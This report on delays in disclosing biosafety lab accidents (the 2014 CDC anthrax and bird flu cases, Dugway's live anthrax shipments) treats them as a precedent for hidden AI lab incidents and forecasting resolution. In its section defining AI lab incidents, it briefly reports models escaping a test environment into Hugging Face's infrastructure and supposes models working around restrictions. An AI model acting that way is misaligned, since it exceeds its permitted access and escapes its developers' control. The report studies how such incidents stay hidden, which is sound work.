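# Unreported biosafety laboratory accidents as a precedent for hidden AI lab incidents

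## How a laboratory accident becomes public

Forecasters now estimate the probability of accidents at AI companies, such as a developer losing control of one of its models this year. When a question's date comes, someone resolves it, or rules on the outcome, using public evidence, so an unreported accident counts as no accident. AI companies are too new to offer much evidence on how often accidents go unreported, but biological laboratories have decades of it. They have had accidents under rules that require them to tell the government, and for some of those accidents outsiders can now date when staff noticed, when managers heard and when the public found out.

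### What a forecasting question counts

Administrators at Metaculus, a forecasting site, resolve questions by comparing events with criteria written in advance. According to the site's guidance, some questions lean towards "No" because they set a high burden of proof or because finding evidence that the event occurred would take a lot of research. A question about a concealed accident fits both descriptions. Administrators can also rule a question "Ambiguous" when accounts conflict or the available material doesn't settle it, but "No" seems the likelier ruling here, since a lack of reports is also what they would expect if no accident had happened. Metaculus sometimes corrects a resolution, but the corrections it describes are mainly for rulings that were wrong on the information available at the time. On a plain reading, that excludes an accident that surfaces three years later.

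Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* also advises question writers to rely on authoritative public sources where they can, and the site turns down most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Writers should also check, using a test from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, that a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event met the criteria. A question about a laboratory accident can pass that test and still resolve wrongly, because an administrator searching online for 15 minutes would not find an accident that the laboratory had kept hidden.

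On Manifold, where people bet play money, one market pays out if there is "a credible, documented incident in 2026" in which an AI system loses control and directly causes more than $100 million in damage. A trader asked whether incidents from before the market opened would count if somebody uncovered one later. Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce ...*, a market on the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), has tighter criteria. It resolves yes only if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses a cyberattack and believes the attackers got the weights of one of its proprietary models. Read literally, the criteria exclude a theft that the company keeps quiet, and also one that a newspaper exposes but the company never confirms. Other markets have looser criteria. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, describes one on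 whether Iran's Supreme Leader would lose power, which is decided by "a consensus of credible reporting". In all of these markets, forecasters have to estimate both whether the event will happen and whether the news will get out in time.

### Biosafety levels and select agents

American laboratories grade their protection against microbes on a scale of four biosafety levels (BSLs). The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gives examples of each. At BSL-1, a student might work on an open bench with a harmless strain of *E. coli*. BSL-2 is for microbes that pose a moderate hazard, such as *Staphylococcus aureus*. BSL-3 is for microbes that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. BSL-4 is for dangerous, exotic agents such as the Ebola and Marburg viruses, and staff there either wear full-body suits with their own air supply or work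 through gas-tight cabinets. Laboratories choose their protection by assessing both the agent and the planned procedures, according to ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, a guide from the US health department's preparedness office.

The levels come from the CDC manual *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which says it is advisory but acknowledges that some people use it as regulation. The most relevant legal duty to report accidents covers select agents, a list of pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants. The list includes the organisms that cause anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease, as well as the poison ricin. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which oversees the laboratories that hold anything on the list.

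The two schemes overlap only partly. Some laboratories registered for select agents work at BSL-2 or below. The tuberculosis bacterium, the CDC's example for BSL-3, is not a select agent, so the select agent rules do not cover a worker breathing it in, even though that is a serious accident.

### Theft, loss and release

The rules cover theft, loss and release. Theft is the unauthorised removal of a select agent, as when an employee pockets a vial. Loss is a failure to account for one, as when the inventory lists twelve vials and the freezer holds eleven. Most of the losses that laboratories reported in 2024 turned out to be record-keeping errors, such as staff using up or destroying material without updating the inventory. Release means either that a worker was exposed to an agent on the job, commonly through a needlestick, or that an agent escaped the primary containment barriers, the innermost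 layer of protection.

*When to Report* (2018), a set of training slides from the Federal Select Agent Program, gives examples of which accidents laboratories must report. A laboratory must report a needlestick to a researcher who was about to inoculate a ferret with highly pathogenic bird flu, whether or not the researcher falls ill. It need not report a spill of plague bacteria from a failed centrifuge cup if the centrifuge is inside a safety cabinet, because the bacteria stayed within primary containment. The slides also list breaches at different biosafety levels: a torn glove at BSL-2, dropped culture plates at BSL-3, and a large gash in a protective suit at BSL-4. These events differ greatly in how worrying they are, but a bare count of releases doesn't distinguish between them.

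### From accident to publication

Before an accident becomes public, someone recognises it, managers hear of it, and then the regulator does. *Entities' Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018), a report from the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), describes the middle steps for select agents. Anyone with approved access must tell the laboratory's Responsible Official, who answers to the government for the laboratory's compliance. That official must notify the regulator within set times, first by phone, fax or email and then on a written form. Suspected thefts and losses are also reported to the police, and the laboratory's response plan may involve public health officials.

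None of these duties involves telling the public. The Federal Select Agent Program's sample *Incident Response Plan*, which laboratories can adapt, lists three responses to a needlestick: caring for the injured person, containing the agent, and notifying the programme. An accident becomes public only if the laboratory chooses to disclose it, the regulator publishes it, or an outsider learns of it and reports it.

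The duty to notify also begins only "upon discovery", so no deadline applies to an accident that nobody has noticed. In one of the training cases, a laboratory routinely inactivates (kills) samples of a BSL-3 agent before sending them to colleagues at lower containment. A researcher in a BSL-2 laboratory notices that some samples have the wrong kind of label, investigates, and finds that the agent in them is still alive. The samples had been unsecured for three days, and without the wrong label it could easily have been longer. Hospital laboratories face a similar problem when staff handle a patient's sample on an open bench and only afterwards identify a select agent in it.

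Four dates are enough to measure the delay. Detection lag runs from the incident to the moment anyone responsible recognises it. Reporting lag runs from recognition to the report that reaches senior management or the regulator. Those two can hear weeks apart, so any figure for reporting lag has to specify which of them it means. Publication lag runs from that report to the first public account. Disclosure lag is the whole stretch:

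disclosure lag = detection lag + reporting lag + publication lag

An invented case shows the arithmetic.

| Date | What happens | Lag that ends here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A vial goes missing | |
| 1 June | A stock check reveals the gap | Detection: 92 days |
| 2 June | The Responsible Official notifies the regulator | Reporting (to the regulator): 1 day |
| 2 December | A newspaper runs the story | Publication: 183 days |

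The disclosure lag is 276 days, even though the laboratory promptly completed the only step with a legal deadline, which is reporting. A forecaster who looked only at compliance with that deadline would badly misjudge when the accident would become public.

In real cases, the steps may happen out of order. A worker may go to a reporter before the regulator hears anything, so the public account comes first. The date of the incident may also be a guess. The government does collect some of the information needed to establish a timeline. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Report of a Release/Loss/Theft (APHIS/CDC Form 3)* has spaces for how long the material was missing and when the laboratory last checked its inventory, plus an appendix for a timeline of events.

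### What "unreported" can mean

An accident can fail to become public at any step, and people use "unreported" for three different failures. Nobody may have recognised the accident, someone may have recognised it but not reported it, or management or the regulator may have received a report but not published it.

How the accident could still become public depends largely on which of these happened. If nobody recognised it, no document describes it, and only a later stock check, test result or illness is likely to expose it. If staff recognised it but kept it to themselves, there may be a witness, a logbook entry or an email. If the regulator has the report, someone can ask for it, though the agency may refuse.

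The CDC has worried about accidents that staff recognise but do not report. From 2013 through 2015, 201 of 275 registered laboratories reported no theft, loss or release. The agency suspected that some laboratories that had not reported for a long time might be under-reporting and might pose more risk than those that reported regularly. At its request, HHS OIG surveyed a hand-picked group of laboratories in 2017. Of the 21 whose answers it used, seven had never reported an event, and all seven said they had never had one that required a report. HHS OIG found no evidence of under-reporting.

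That finding is weaker than it sounds, because the investigators did not verify the answers. They only checked whether CDC inspectors had faulted any of the seven for failing to report from 2013 through 2015. The inspectors had not, but they could well have missed an accident that staff left out of the paperwork. However, one would expect the seven to have fewer accidents, since they were smaller, with an average of three laboratories each against nine for the rest, and three of the seven worked no higher than BSL-2.

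The survey is more informative about motives. Ten of the 21 respondents named actual or potential obstacles to reporting, and eight of those ten cited fear of the consequences, mostly punishment or a damaged reputation. Three called the process burdensome. One suggestion was to "decriminalize" reporting, because laboratories saw the prevailing attitude as "guilty first". Respondents were answering a federal inspector, so they had reason not to admit that fear had ever stopped them from reporting. Staff may also leave a known event unreported because they judge in good faith that the rules do not require a report, as with the plague sample that spilled inside its cabinet.

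Lags can be measured only for incidents that became public. Completeness also accounts for the rest, because it covers both the share of all incidents that become public and how much the public learns about each one (place, agent, cause, harm). A source can include most incidents but give few details about them. If a regulator publishes a yearly total, every release reported to it is public in a sense, but readers cannot tell which laboratory had the accident or what escaped, and a forecasting question about a particular laboratory could not be resolved from the total. The share of incidents that become public can only be estimated, because the number of all incidents includes accidents that nobody recognised, which cannot be counted.

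### What counts as an AI lab incident

An AI lab incident occurs when a model at a company that develops AI models, or the arrangements for containing or protecting it, goes wrong in a way that causes harm or could have. The term is loose, and three kinds of case come up most often in forecasting.

One kind of incident is a model acting outside its permitted bounds. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, calls severe cases "loss of control". IST's *Q&A* (2026) defines this as models diverging from authorised constraints so far that a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain the undesired outcomes. A model that works around a restriction and is then shut down has acted outside its bounds but does not meet that definition. A forecasting question that uses the phrase without defining it may therefore lead to a dispute over how it resolves.

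Model weights can also be stolen. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission, and because copying leaves the original in place, the developer can't discover the theft by checking for missing files.

The last is a failed test environment. Developers test models in closed-off systems, often on tasks they would not want attempted on real ones, and a fault in the set-up can let a model out. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes a July 2026 case in which OpenAI models got into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had detected and contained an autonomous agent there, and had relied substantially on its own AI-based defences to detect it.

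## Live anthrax mistaken for dead, 2014 and 2015

Hugging Face had to notice the agent in its systems before it could disclose the incident. In two anthrax accidents at US government laboratories, the hard part was noticing that bacteria had survived. Staff treated the bacteria to kill them, saw no growth when they tested the result, and passed the material to laboratories with less protection. Staff at the CDC in Atlanta discovered the mistake after eight days. At Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, the same kind of mistake recurred from 2004 until 2015.

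### The CDC extracts, June 2014

Scientists at the CDC's bioterrorism laboratory wanted to know whether MALDI-TOF mass spectrometry, which identifies bacteria by their proteins, could detect anthrax faster than existing methods. The equipment was in a BSL-2 laboratory, so the bacteria had to be killed before they left the BSL-3 laboratory. According to the CDC's *Report on the potential exposure to anthrax*, a scientist prepared extracts from eight select agents, including anthrax, on 5 June 2014.

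The method came from colleagues who had used it on *Brucella*, the bacteria that cause brucellosis. It used ethanol, then ten minutes in formic acid, then a second solvent. Unlike *Brucella*, anthrax forms spores, which are dormant and can survive chemicals that kill growing cells. Nobody had shown that the treatment killed them. The CDC later pointed out that a 2012 paper had already concluded that the formic acid method did not sterilise anthrax, and that the procedures in that paper and an earlier one both included a fine filter to remove the spores.

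The safety check was weak as well. After the ten minutes in acid, the scientist spread a little of each extract on a plate of agar, a jelly on which bacteria grow, to see whether anything was still alive. The colleagues recommended waiting 48 hours before reading the plates, but after a phone call the scientist believed that 24 was enough. Live bacteria could still be present on a plate that showed no growth after 24 hours. The CDC doubted that the extra day would have helped, because the treatment had damaged the bacteria and leftover chemicals on the plates could have held back their growth.

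The plates showed no growth on 6 June, so the scientist moved the extracts to the BSL-2 laboratory next door and, over the following week, to two more laboratories. The plates were supposed to be steam-sterilised in an autoclave and thrown away, but the scientist had trouble opening the autoclave door and put them back in the incubator, where they stayed for another seven days. On 13 June a second scientist took them out for disposal and saw anthrax growing on one. The CDC acknowledged that if the plates had gone into the autoclave as planned, "the event would not have been discovered".

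The detection lag was eight days, counted from 5 June. The laboratory immediately told the CDC's Responsible Official and the CDC division that helps run the Federal Select Agent Program, so the reporting lag to the regulator was nominally zero. But that division is part of the CDC, and under a 2012 agreement meant to ensure objectivity, the Department of Agriculture leads inspections of the CDC's own laboratories. Dick (2014), in *Testimony of Dr. Jere Dick*, told Congress on the department's behalf that its inspectors heard about the incident on 19 June. The public heard the same day, so the disclosure lag was 14 days and the publication lag, counted from the report to the CDC's division, was six days. The CDC published its full report 22 days later, on 11 July.

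Senior managers knew about the accident well before the public did. The CDC's director, Frieden, testified in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident* that he had ordered the laboratory closed on 16 June. The CDC found that some staff had serious reservations about telling people widely before verifying the facts, and it conceded that it should have spoken earlier. Scientists working nearby learned of the accident by watching colleagues close and decontaminate laboratories. Dick's inspectors found that people without approval to handle select agents could still enter potentially contaminated areas until at least 17 June. According to a staff memo for the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Hearing on “Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident”* (2014), Frieden apologised on 20 June to CDC staff for the delay.

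Quite possibly, no live anthrax left the BSL-3 laboratory. The extracts that left had been in the chemicals for 24 hours, while the plate that grew bacteria held extract treated for only ten minutes. When the CDC repeated the 24-hour treatment on 50,000 spores, only four colonies grew. The treatment killed all the growing cells. Tests of laboratory surfaces found no live anthrax, and nobody fell ill. The CDC concluded that exposure was "extremely unlikely", though not impossible. Dick nevertheless told Congress that the inspection had confirmed an unintentional release. A forecasting question about a "release" could therefore have resolved yes based on what the inspectors reported, but a question about workers breathing in live anthrax probably would not have.

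### How the public account changed

The first public estimate of how many people were involved was low. On 19 June the CDC said it was monitoring about 75 staff and giving them antibiotics, according to *CDC probes anthrax exposure at its research labs*, a report from the news service of CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. A CDC safety official said that seven researchers might have had direct contact with live samples, and that it was too early to say whether the failure was accidental or deliberate. The CDC said the samples had gone to three BSL-2 laboratories, but Dick's inspectors later concluded that workers might have been exposed in seven laboratories across three buildings.

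The CDC then raised its count of people at possible risk to 84. On 30 June, after asking staff where they had been, it cut the count to 62, as CIDRAP's *CDC scales back risk group in anthrax lab breach* recorded. Of these, 29 might have been exposed to airborne spores, and the CDC advised them to keep taking antibiotics. The other 33 had been in or near the affected laboratory. In July, Frieden testified that the agency had recommended antibiotics to 81 people and had since established that only about half could have been exposed.

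Two years later, CDC researchers Nolen, Traxler and colleagues reported much larger numbers in *Postexposure Prophylaxis After Possible Anthrax Exposure*. They wrote that the agency first recommended preventive treatment to all 237 people who had worked in two of the laboratories during the period of possible exposure. After about four days, it cleared 195 of them and advised the other 42 to finish a 60-day course of antibiotics and be vaccinated. Forty-two is about half of Frieden's 81, so the two accounts roughly agree on who remained at risk. They conflict on how many people the CDC first told to take antibiotics, and neither explains the difference.

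Some of the confusion about who had been exposed was unintentional. Staff often followed colleagues through secure doors without swiping their own cards, and the scientists who had carried the samples gave incomplete or inaccurate accounts of their routes. The CDC also had no procedure for quickly identifying exposed people, and it was slow to check door records and security video. But a forecasting question on whether the CDC would offer antibiotics to more than 100 of its staff would have resolved "No" on the figures available in 2014 and "Yes" on those published in 2016. Anyone resolving a question on the first week's numbers should expect them to change.

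### Older accidents in the July report

In its 11 July report, the CDC acknowledged four similar incidents from the previous decade. One was a bird flu contamination earlier that year, and the other three were much older.

In March and April 2006, the same bioterrorism laboratory sent out anthrax material it believed it had killed. One recipient, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tested its vials on arrival and found live bacteria. By May the CDC had judged the transfers an apparent violation of the select agent rules. The accident was recognized within about two months but did not become widely known for another eight years.

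Also in 2006, a different CDC laboratory sent three shipments containing live *Clostridium botulinum*, the bacterium that produces botulinum toxin, to an outside laboratory that was not registered to hold it. The *Brucella* case took longer to recognise. From as early as 2001, the CDC had been shipping what it thought was a weakened vaccine strain, which is not a select agent. In 2009, newly available tests showed that it was a different strain that was a select agent. For the earliest shipments, the mistake took about eight years to detect and about five more to be published.

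*US admits lax handling of deadly pathogens*, a *Washington Post* report (Sun and Dennis, 2014), presented the incidents as newly revealed. That was not entirely true of the botulinum shipments, which HHS OIG had covered in a 2010 audit. Outsiders may have learned little from the audit, though, since the House committee's staff mentioned that redacted versions of the inspector general's reports were in circulation. The staff cited no disclosure before July 2014 of the 2006 anthrax shipments or the *Brucella* shipments.

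The committee had asked about CDC safety two years earlier, and in August 2012 the agency sent it a list of incidents dating back to January 2005. The list left out all three of these older accidents. The CDC may have concealed them, or they may have fallen outside the list's scope, since its title limited it to a single building on the CDC campus.

Poor publicity also caused problems inside the CDC. According to the House staff, the scientists involved in the 2014 accident had not known about the 2006 accident in their own laboratory. After the 2006 accident, the laboratory had tightened its procedures only for DNA preparations, but the 2014 extracts were protein. All three older accidents became widely known only when the CDC had to investigate a new one. A year with no known accidents at a laboratory may therefore mean only that nothing has yet prompted anyone to check its records.

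### Dugway's shipments, 2004 to 2015

Dugway produced killed anthrax spores in bulk. Because dead spores keep their outer structure, other laboratories could use them to develop detectors, diagnostic tests and other defences. Dugway killed the spores with gamma radiation, tested a portion of each batch for survivors, and issued what the Army called a death certificate.

On 22 May 2015 a private company in Maryland told the CDC that it had found live spores in one of these shipments. According to BuzzFeed, a senior Pentagon official later said that the company had tested its sample only because it arrived without a certificate. As at the CDC, the error was discovered because of a departure from routine. The other recipients had certificates stating that the anthrax was dead, so they had little reason to check.

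The Army then had Dugway retest the batches it still held. According to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015), Dugway had made 86 batches since 2004 and still had 33, of which 17 contained live spores. Dugway no longer had the other 53 to retest, so the total number of live batches could be higher than 17.

In its review, published that July, the Defense Department counted 86 laboratories in the United States and seven other countries that had received live spores from Dugway over about a decade, as summarised in CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*. (The number of batches was also 86, by coincidence.) Many recipients had passed samples on, and investigators took months to trace them all. Including these secondhand recipients, the total number of laboratories was 183 on the day the review came out and 192 five days later. By December it had reached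 194, across all 50 states and nine foreign countries. *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018), from GAO, Congress's auditors, put the number of live shipments at 575.

The reviewers mainly blamed the test. Dugway checked only 5% of each sample, the smallest share of any of the department's four anthrax laboratories. If n live spores are scattered at random through a sample, the chance that a 5% portion contains none of them is 0.95^n. With ten live spores, the test would miss them all about 60% of the time. With 60, it would still miss them all about 5% of the time. Even these figures assume that every live spore in the tested portion grows in time to be seen. The reviewers had reason to doubt that, because spores injured by radiation can be slow to germinate and Dugway began testing very soon after irradiation.

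The Army's investigators were less sure that better testing at the time would have caught the problem. They said some spores may have repaired themselves in storage, so a batch could have passed a properly conducted test and still contained live spores later. They also noted that guaranteeing a sample has no live spores would require testing all of it, leaving none to ship.

Dugway had warnings that irradiation did not always kill its anthrax. *Continuing Concerns with the Federal Select Agent Program* (2016), the record of a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing in July 2015, includes testimony from the CDC's Daniel Sosin that Dugway's staff had seen growth after irradiation on multiple production runs. They routinely irradiated those batches again, but Sosin thought they should have concluded that the method had too little margin for error. At the same hearing, a lawyer for the health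 department's inspector general described a shipment from April 2007 that the recipient tested and found to contain live anthrax. The inspector general established that Dugway had ignored its own test showing the same thing. Dugway received a letter notifying it of a violation, but the shipments continued for another eight years.

Illness didn't reveal the error either. According to Sosin (2015), in *Review of Department of Defense Anthrax Incident*, no laboratory researcher working with the Dugway samples had been diagnosed with anthrax in more than a decade. A diagnosis was one of the few ways the error could have been discovered without a test.

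### One recipient's timeline

Stanford University was one of the laboratories the CDC warned. It had received a vial from the Defense Department on 22 July 2014 for immune system research, and staff last opened it a week later (Palo Alto Online, 2015). The warning came on 26 May 2015, and Stanford made a public statement two days later. *CDC investigates shipment of potentially live anthrax to Stanford lab* (Zaw, 2015) reported that two people had handled the material under appropriate biosafety guidelines. The CDC said only that the vial might contain live anthrax and was very unlikely to pose any risk.

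| Case | Start | Recognised | First public account | Detection lag | Recognition to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC extracts | 5 June 2014 | 13 June 2014 | 19 June 2014 | 8 days | 6 days |
| Stanford vial | 22 July 2014 | 26 May 2015 | 28 May 2015 | 308 days | 2 days |
| Earliest live Dugway shipments | 2004 | 22 May 2015 | by 28 May 2015 | more than 10 years | at most 6 days |

In all three cases, the news came out within a week of somebody recognising the problem. The cases differ almost entirely in how long the problem took to detect. The last row is a simplification, because people at Dugway and in government knew in 2007 that one batch shipped that year had gone out alive. They did not recognise until 2015 that the method itself was failing.

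The warning would have come too late to be of much use to Stanford's two researchers if they had been infected. They had last opened the vial 301 days before it arrived, and anthrax usually develops within a week, though it occasionally takes around 60 days. If the sample had been more dangerous, the laboratory would probably have learned of the problem when an employee got sick.

### Undetected failure and concealment

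For eight days nobody at the CDC knew that the check had failed, so nobody could have concealed it. When a scientist found out, the laboratory reported it at once. The Dugway case is less clear. Defense One's *You're Safe-ish from Anthrax, For Now* (2015) quotes Defense Department reviewers as writing that staff "appear to have followed their own protocols correctly", and a department official told the House committee that the failure was neither wilful nor nefarious.

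The Army's own investigators were harsher five months later. They found that some staff had manipulated the documents used to certify anthrax as dead, and that Dugway's leaders had played down earlier mishaps in reports to headquarters. They did not find any individual or institution directly responsible for the live shipments, but they wrote that one former commander "repeatedly deflected blame", as quoted in PBS's *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax*. If Dugway had been more candid, it might well have found the fault years sooner.

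Still, dishonesty at Dugway can't explain why the recipients failed to notice. Nearly 200 laboratories held the material, some for years, and had good reason to complain if they found live anthrax in it, but most evidently never checked. This is the better evidence that a serious failure can stay hidden for a decade without a cover-up. The same could happen with an AI test environment that its developers wrongly believe is sealed.

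If the autoclave door had opened, whistleblower protections, records requests and penalties for hiding accidents would not have exposed the CDC's error. In 2006, 2007 and 2015, recipients exposed such errors by testing samples that the senders had declared dead. Inspectors were little help at Dugway, where they came every two or three years and, according to the Army, did not review the production protocols.

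These cases are a poor sample for estimating how many similar failures remain undiscovered, because both came to light partly by luck. Even the number of recognised failures is uncertain. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) concluded that the number of incidents from 2003 through 2015 in which laboratories failed to fully inactivate a pathogen was unknown, partly because the Federal Select Agent Program's reporting forms did not require laboratories to identify them. The programme counted ten and GAO found eleven more, so there were at least 21.

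## The bird flu contamination at the CDC, 2014

The anthrax accidents stayed hidden because the people who could have reported them had mostly not noticed them. In another CDC accident from 2014, the agency's flu laboratory contaminated a mild bird flu virus with a deadly one and shipped it to the Department of Agriculture. The laboratory's scientists learned of the mistake on 23 May but did not tell their managers for weeks, and the CDC's leaders did not hear about it until 9 July.

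### From the flask to the chickens

On 15 January 2014 the laboratory received one sample of H9N2 bird flu from Hong Kong and two samples of H5N1 from Vietnam. H9N2 causes only mild disease in poultry. H5N1 is a select agent, and these strains of it could make both poultry and people severely ill. According to the CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014), published on 15 August, a scientist put the viruses into separate cell cultures on 17 January to grow more of each, and some H5N1 got into the H9N2.

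The following week a researcher at the Department of Agriculture's Southeast Poultry Research Laboratory in Athens, Georgia, asked for some H9N2 to test a poultry vaccine. The CDC grew a second batch from the first and sent part of it by overnight courier on 12 March. Growing the virus again had made the contamination worse. Later tests found an H5N1 signal 1,000 to 10,000 times as strong in the second batch as in the first.

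The CDC missed several chances to notice the contamination. Before shipping the virus, staff confirmed that it contained H9N2 but did not check for other flu strains. They later infected two ferrets with the first batch, and neither fell ill, although ferrets with H5N1 usually do. A second CDC team had been working with the virus since February without realising it was contaminated.

The poultry laboratory discovered the contamination because the chickens it gave the virus to died. Its scientists then sequenced the virus, identified H5N1, and told the CDC on 23 May. Chickens are among the best animals for revealing this mistake, since "highly pathogenic" refers to a virus's effect on poultry. If the laboratory had wanted the H9N2 for another purpose, the contamination could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

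Nobody is known to have caught the virus. Staff at both laboratories handled it at BSL-3 with extra precautions, which at the CDC included wearing respirators and showering before leaving.

| Date in 2014 | What happens | Lag that ends here |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | H5N1 contaminates the H9N2 culture | |
| 12 March | The CDC ships the virus to Athens | |
| 23 May | The poultry laboratory warns the CDC team lead | Detection: 126 days |
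| 23 June | The team lead tells the branch chief | |
| 2 July | The team lead tells the division director | |
| 9 July | Senior leadership and the regulator hear | Reporting (to both): 47 days |
| 11 July | The CDC tells the public | Publication: 2 days |

The disclosure lag was 175 days. Detection took up most of it, as with Dugway's anthrax, but here the reporting lag was substantial too.

The lag would have seemed shorter if calculated from the first public accounts. In July, Frieden told Congress that the contamination had happened in March, and an early CDC graphic, *Timeline for Influenza H5N1 Incident*, starts with the shipment on 12 March, which gives a lag of 121 days. On the day of the announcement, Jeanty (2014) wrote in *Following anthrax, bird flu incidents, CDC reviews lab safety protocol* that the incident had first occurred six weeks earlier, which was roughly when the CDC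 learned of it. A forecaster who collects disclosure lags from first-day news stories may therefore underestimate them, because investigators can later find that an accident began earlier than first thought.

### Fifty-one minutes

Investigators had to work out the January date from indirect evidence because the scientist had kept no notebook or other record of how the work was done. In an interview, the scientist described adding the H9N2 to its cells, decontaminating the safety cabinet, and then adding the H5N1 to its own cells. Each step takes about 30 minutes, so this procedure would have taken at least 90 minutes, plus time to set up, shower and change.

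The access records contradicted this. Card readers showed the scientist entering the high-containment suite at 10:13 and opening the freezer that held the viruses at 10:50 and again at 10:54. The scientist signed out by hand at 11:45, so all the work after the second freezer opening, plus the shower, took at most 51 minutes. The scientist admitted rushing to make a noon meeting but, almost six months later, could not remember the details of that morning.

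Genetic tests supported the date. The original Hong Kong sample showed no sign of H5N1, and the contaminating virus was identical to one of the two Vietnamese strains the scientist had handled that morning. Investigators also compared it with related strains the laboratory had used in the two weeks before and after, but those belonged to different branches of the H5N1 family.

None of this established how the H5N1 got into the wrong culture. The scientist described handling the H9N2 first, which would not explain the contamination. The scientist may have had both viruses in the cabinet at once, or handled the H5N1 first and not cleaned up properly. *U.S. CDC says it 'may never know' how bird flu mishap occurred* (Steenhuysen, 2014) reports that a CDC spokesman had already warned in July that the agency might never find out, because staff had probably thrown away the materials.

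The door and freezer records were valuable because they did not depend on anyone's memory or honesty. But they were useful only to investigators who already knew something had gone wrong. Before the chickens died, nobody had a reason to check how long one scientist had spent in the laboratory in January.

### Why the team lead did not report it

The poultry laboratory warned the lead of the CDC team that had grown the virus. The team tested its own stock that day and confirmed the contamination. The team lead did not tell the branch chief, the division's associate director for laboratory science, or the scientist responsible for the division's select agent work.

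The team lead told investigators that the first concern had been wasting a colleague's resources. The team lead later considered the select agent rules, but they did not seem to apply. The team lead reasoned that no release had occurred because the virus had stayed in suitable containment in both the sending and receiving labs.

The written guidance did little to correct that view. Neither the Federal Select Agent Program nor the CDC's internal select agent office listed an unauthorised transfer among the events to report as a release. The team lead had completed the required online training, but none of the reporting scenarios it tested resembled this one. On 7 May, 16 days before the warning arrived, the flu division had finished its own flow chart on whom to notify, but the chart covered only possible exposures, injuries and illnesses.

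Even so, the team lead had some of the facts wrong. CDC staff had used the contaminated virus in an animal facility that had the right containment but was not registered for select agents. Moving it there broke the rules, and so did sending it to Athens without prior approval. It had also travelled in packaging that was meant for less dangerous microbes and only had to pass less strict durability tests.

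Federal officials disagreed about what counted as a "release." Frieden told Congress that neither the anthrax accident nor the flu accident had released a pathogen, but the Department of Agriculture's inspectors had counted the anthrax accident as a release. A forecasting question about releases could therefore have included the anthrax accident and left out the flu accident, even though live H5N1 had left the CDC.

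### Poor judgment or ambiguous rules

The CDC attributed the delay mainly to "a lack of sound professional judgment by those aware of the contamination" and to insufficient or ambiguous reporting requirements. The second point was partly self-criticism, since the CDC helps run the programme that issues the guidance.

The best evidence against the rules is that so many people failed to see a reportable event, since it is unlikely that they all simply had poor judgment. The branch chief heard on 23 June, but was first concerned with where the virus had gone and did not think of select agent reporting. The division director heard on 2 July and thought there was too little information to decide. The poultry laboratory had identified the H5N1 itself but gave no indication that it planned to report it. When a journalist asked Frieden whether the laboratory should have reported it, he referred her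 to the Department of Agriculture, according to the transcript in the workplace safety magazine ISHN's *CDC chief on recent lab incidents* (2014). The department did not answer when Reuters asked the same question for *Sloppy science blamed for U.S. bird flu scare* (2014).

However, ambiguous rules can't explain why the team lead failed to warn the second CDC team, which still had the virus a month later. Colleagues clearly should know that their samples contain H5N1, regardless of any legal definition. The CDC similarly argued that the team lead should have told the branch chief immediately even if no select agent had been involved.

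The rules also covered doubtful cases. Once a laboratory has notified the regulator, the regulator can decide that a full written report is unnecessary. Here the team lead decided alone that the event wasn't reportable, so the regulator never got to consider it.

Ambiguity probably explains much of the delay in telling the regulator, but telling the second team nothing for a month looks like poor judgment.

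At the House hearing on 16 July, the subcommittee's chairman, Tim Murphy, asked whether the delay amounted to a cover-up. Frieden replied that the CDC had found no evidence of one and that staff seemed not to have recognised an emergency, according to CIDRAP's *Congress probes lapses at high-containment labs*. The CDC's August report also concluded that the delay did not appear deliberate. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University biologist who had testified at the hearing, told Reuters that this "strains credulity" and called for a civil or criminal investigation.

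The evidence doesn't settle whether people kept quiet to hide the accident. The team lead's explanation comes from interviews with CDC colleagues, after the director had promised to discipline people who failed to report. But keeping quiet would have been a poor way to hide the accident, because scientists in another government department had discovered it and had the genetic sequence to prove it. The Department of Agriculture also investigated, and its report shared many of the CDC's findings, according to a CDC statement (2014).

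If the team lead made an honest mistake, tougher penalties for concealment would not have helped much, because people who believe an event isn't reportable don't think they are concealing anything.

### What moved the report upward

The second CDC team prompted the first report to a manager, apparently by accident. On 23 June its lead emailed the first team that a drug-resistance test on the H9N2 had given odd results. The lead suspected a mistake in their own laboratory and asked for the virus to be sequenced, which would have revealed the H5N1. The first team's lead phoned the branch chief the same day.

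CBS News' *CDC: Scientist kept mum about dangerous bird flu blunder* presented this as a scientist owning up only after colleagues noticed something wrong. The timing fits that account, but it also fits a scientist who had thought of the contamination as a problem for the poultry laboratory and realised only then that it was affecting colleagues at the CDC.

The branch chief told the second team what had happened and checked that no other team in the branch had worked with the virus. The next steps were slow, and the CDC gave mundane reasons for the delays. The team lead and branch chief did not discuss the incident again until 2 July, the first day they were both in the office. The division director heard about it that day, asked for more information, and told the division's select agent lead on 7 July. Everyone involved met on 8 July, the first date they were all available, agreed to report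 the incident, and did so the next day. These steps took 16 of the 47 days, and by then nobody was arguing that the matter should stay within the team.

All this happened during the anthrax inquiry, and some of the dates coincide. The Department of Agriculture's inspectors began work at the CDC on 23 June, the day of the email. On 2 July, the day the flu division's director heard about the H5N1, the inspectors briefed CDC officials on the anthrax failings, according to the USDA. The House subcommittee's notice of its anthrax hearing, copied in the blog post *Upcoming House Sub-Committee Hearing On Lab Safety* (2014), is dated 8 July, the day the flu managers agreed to report.

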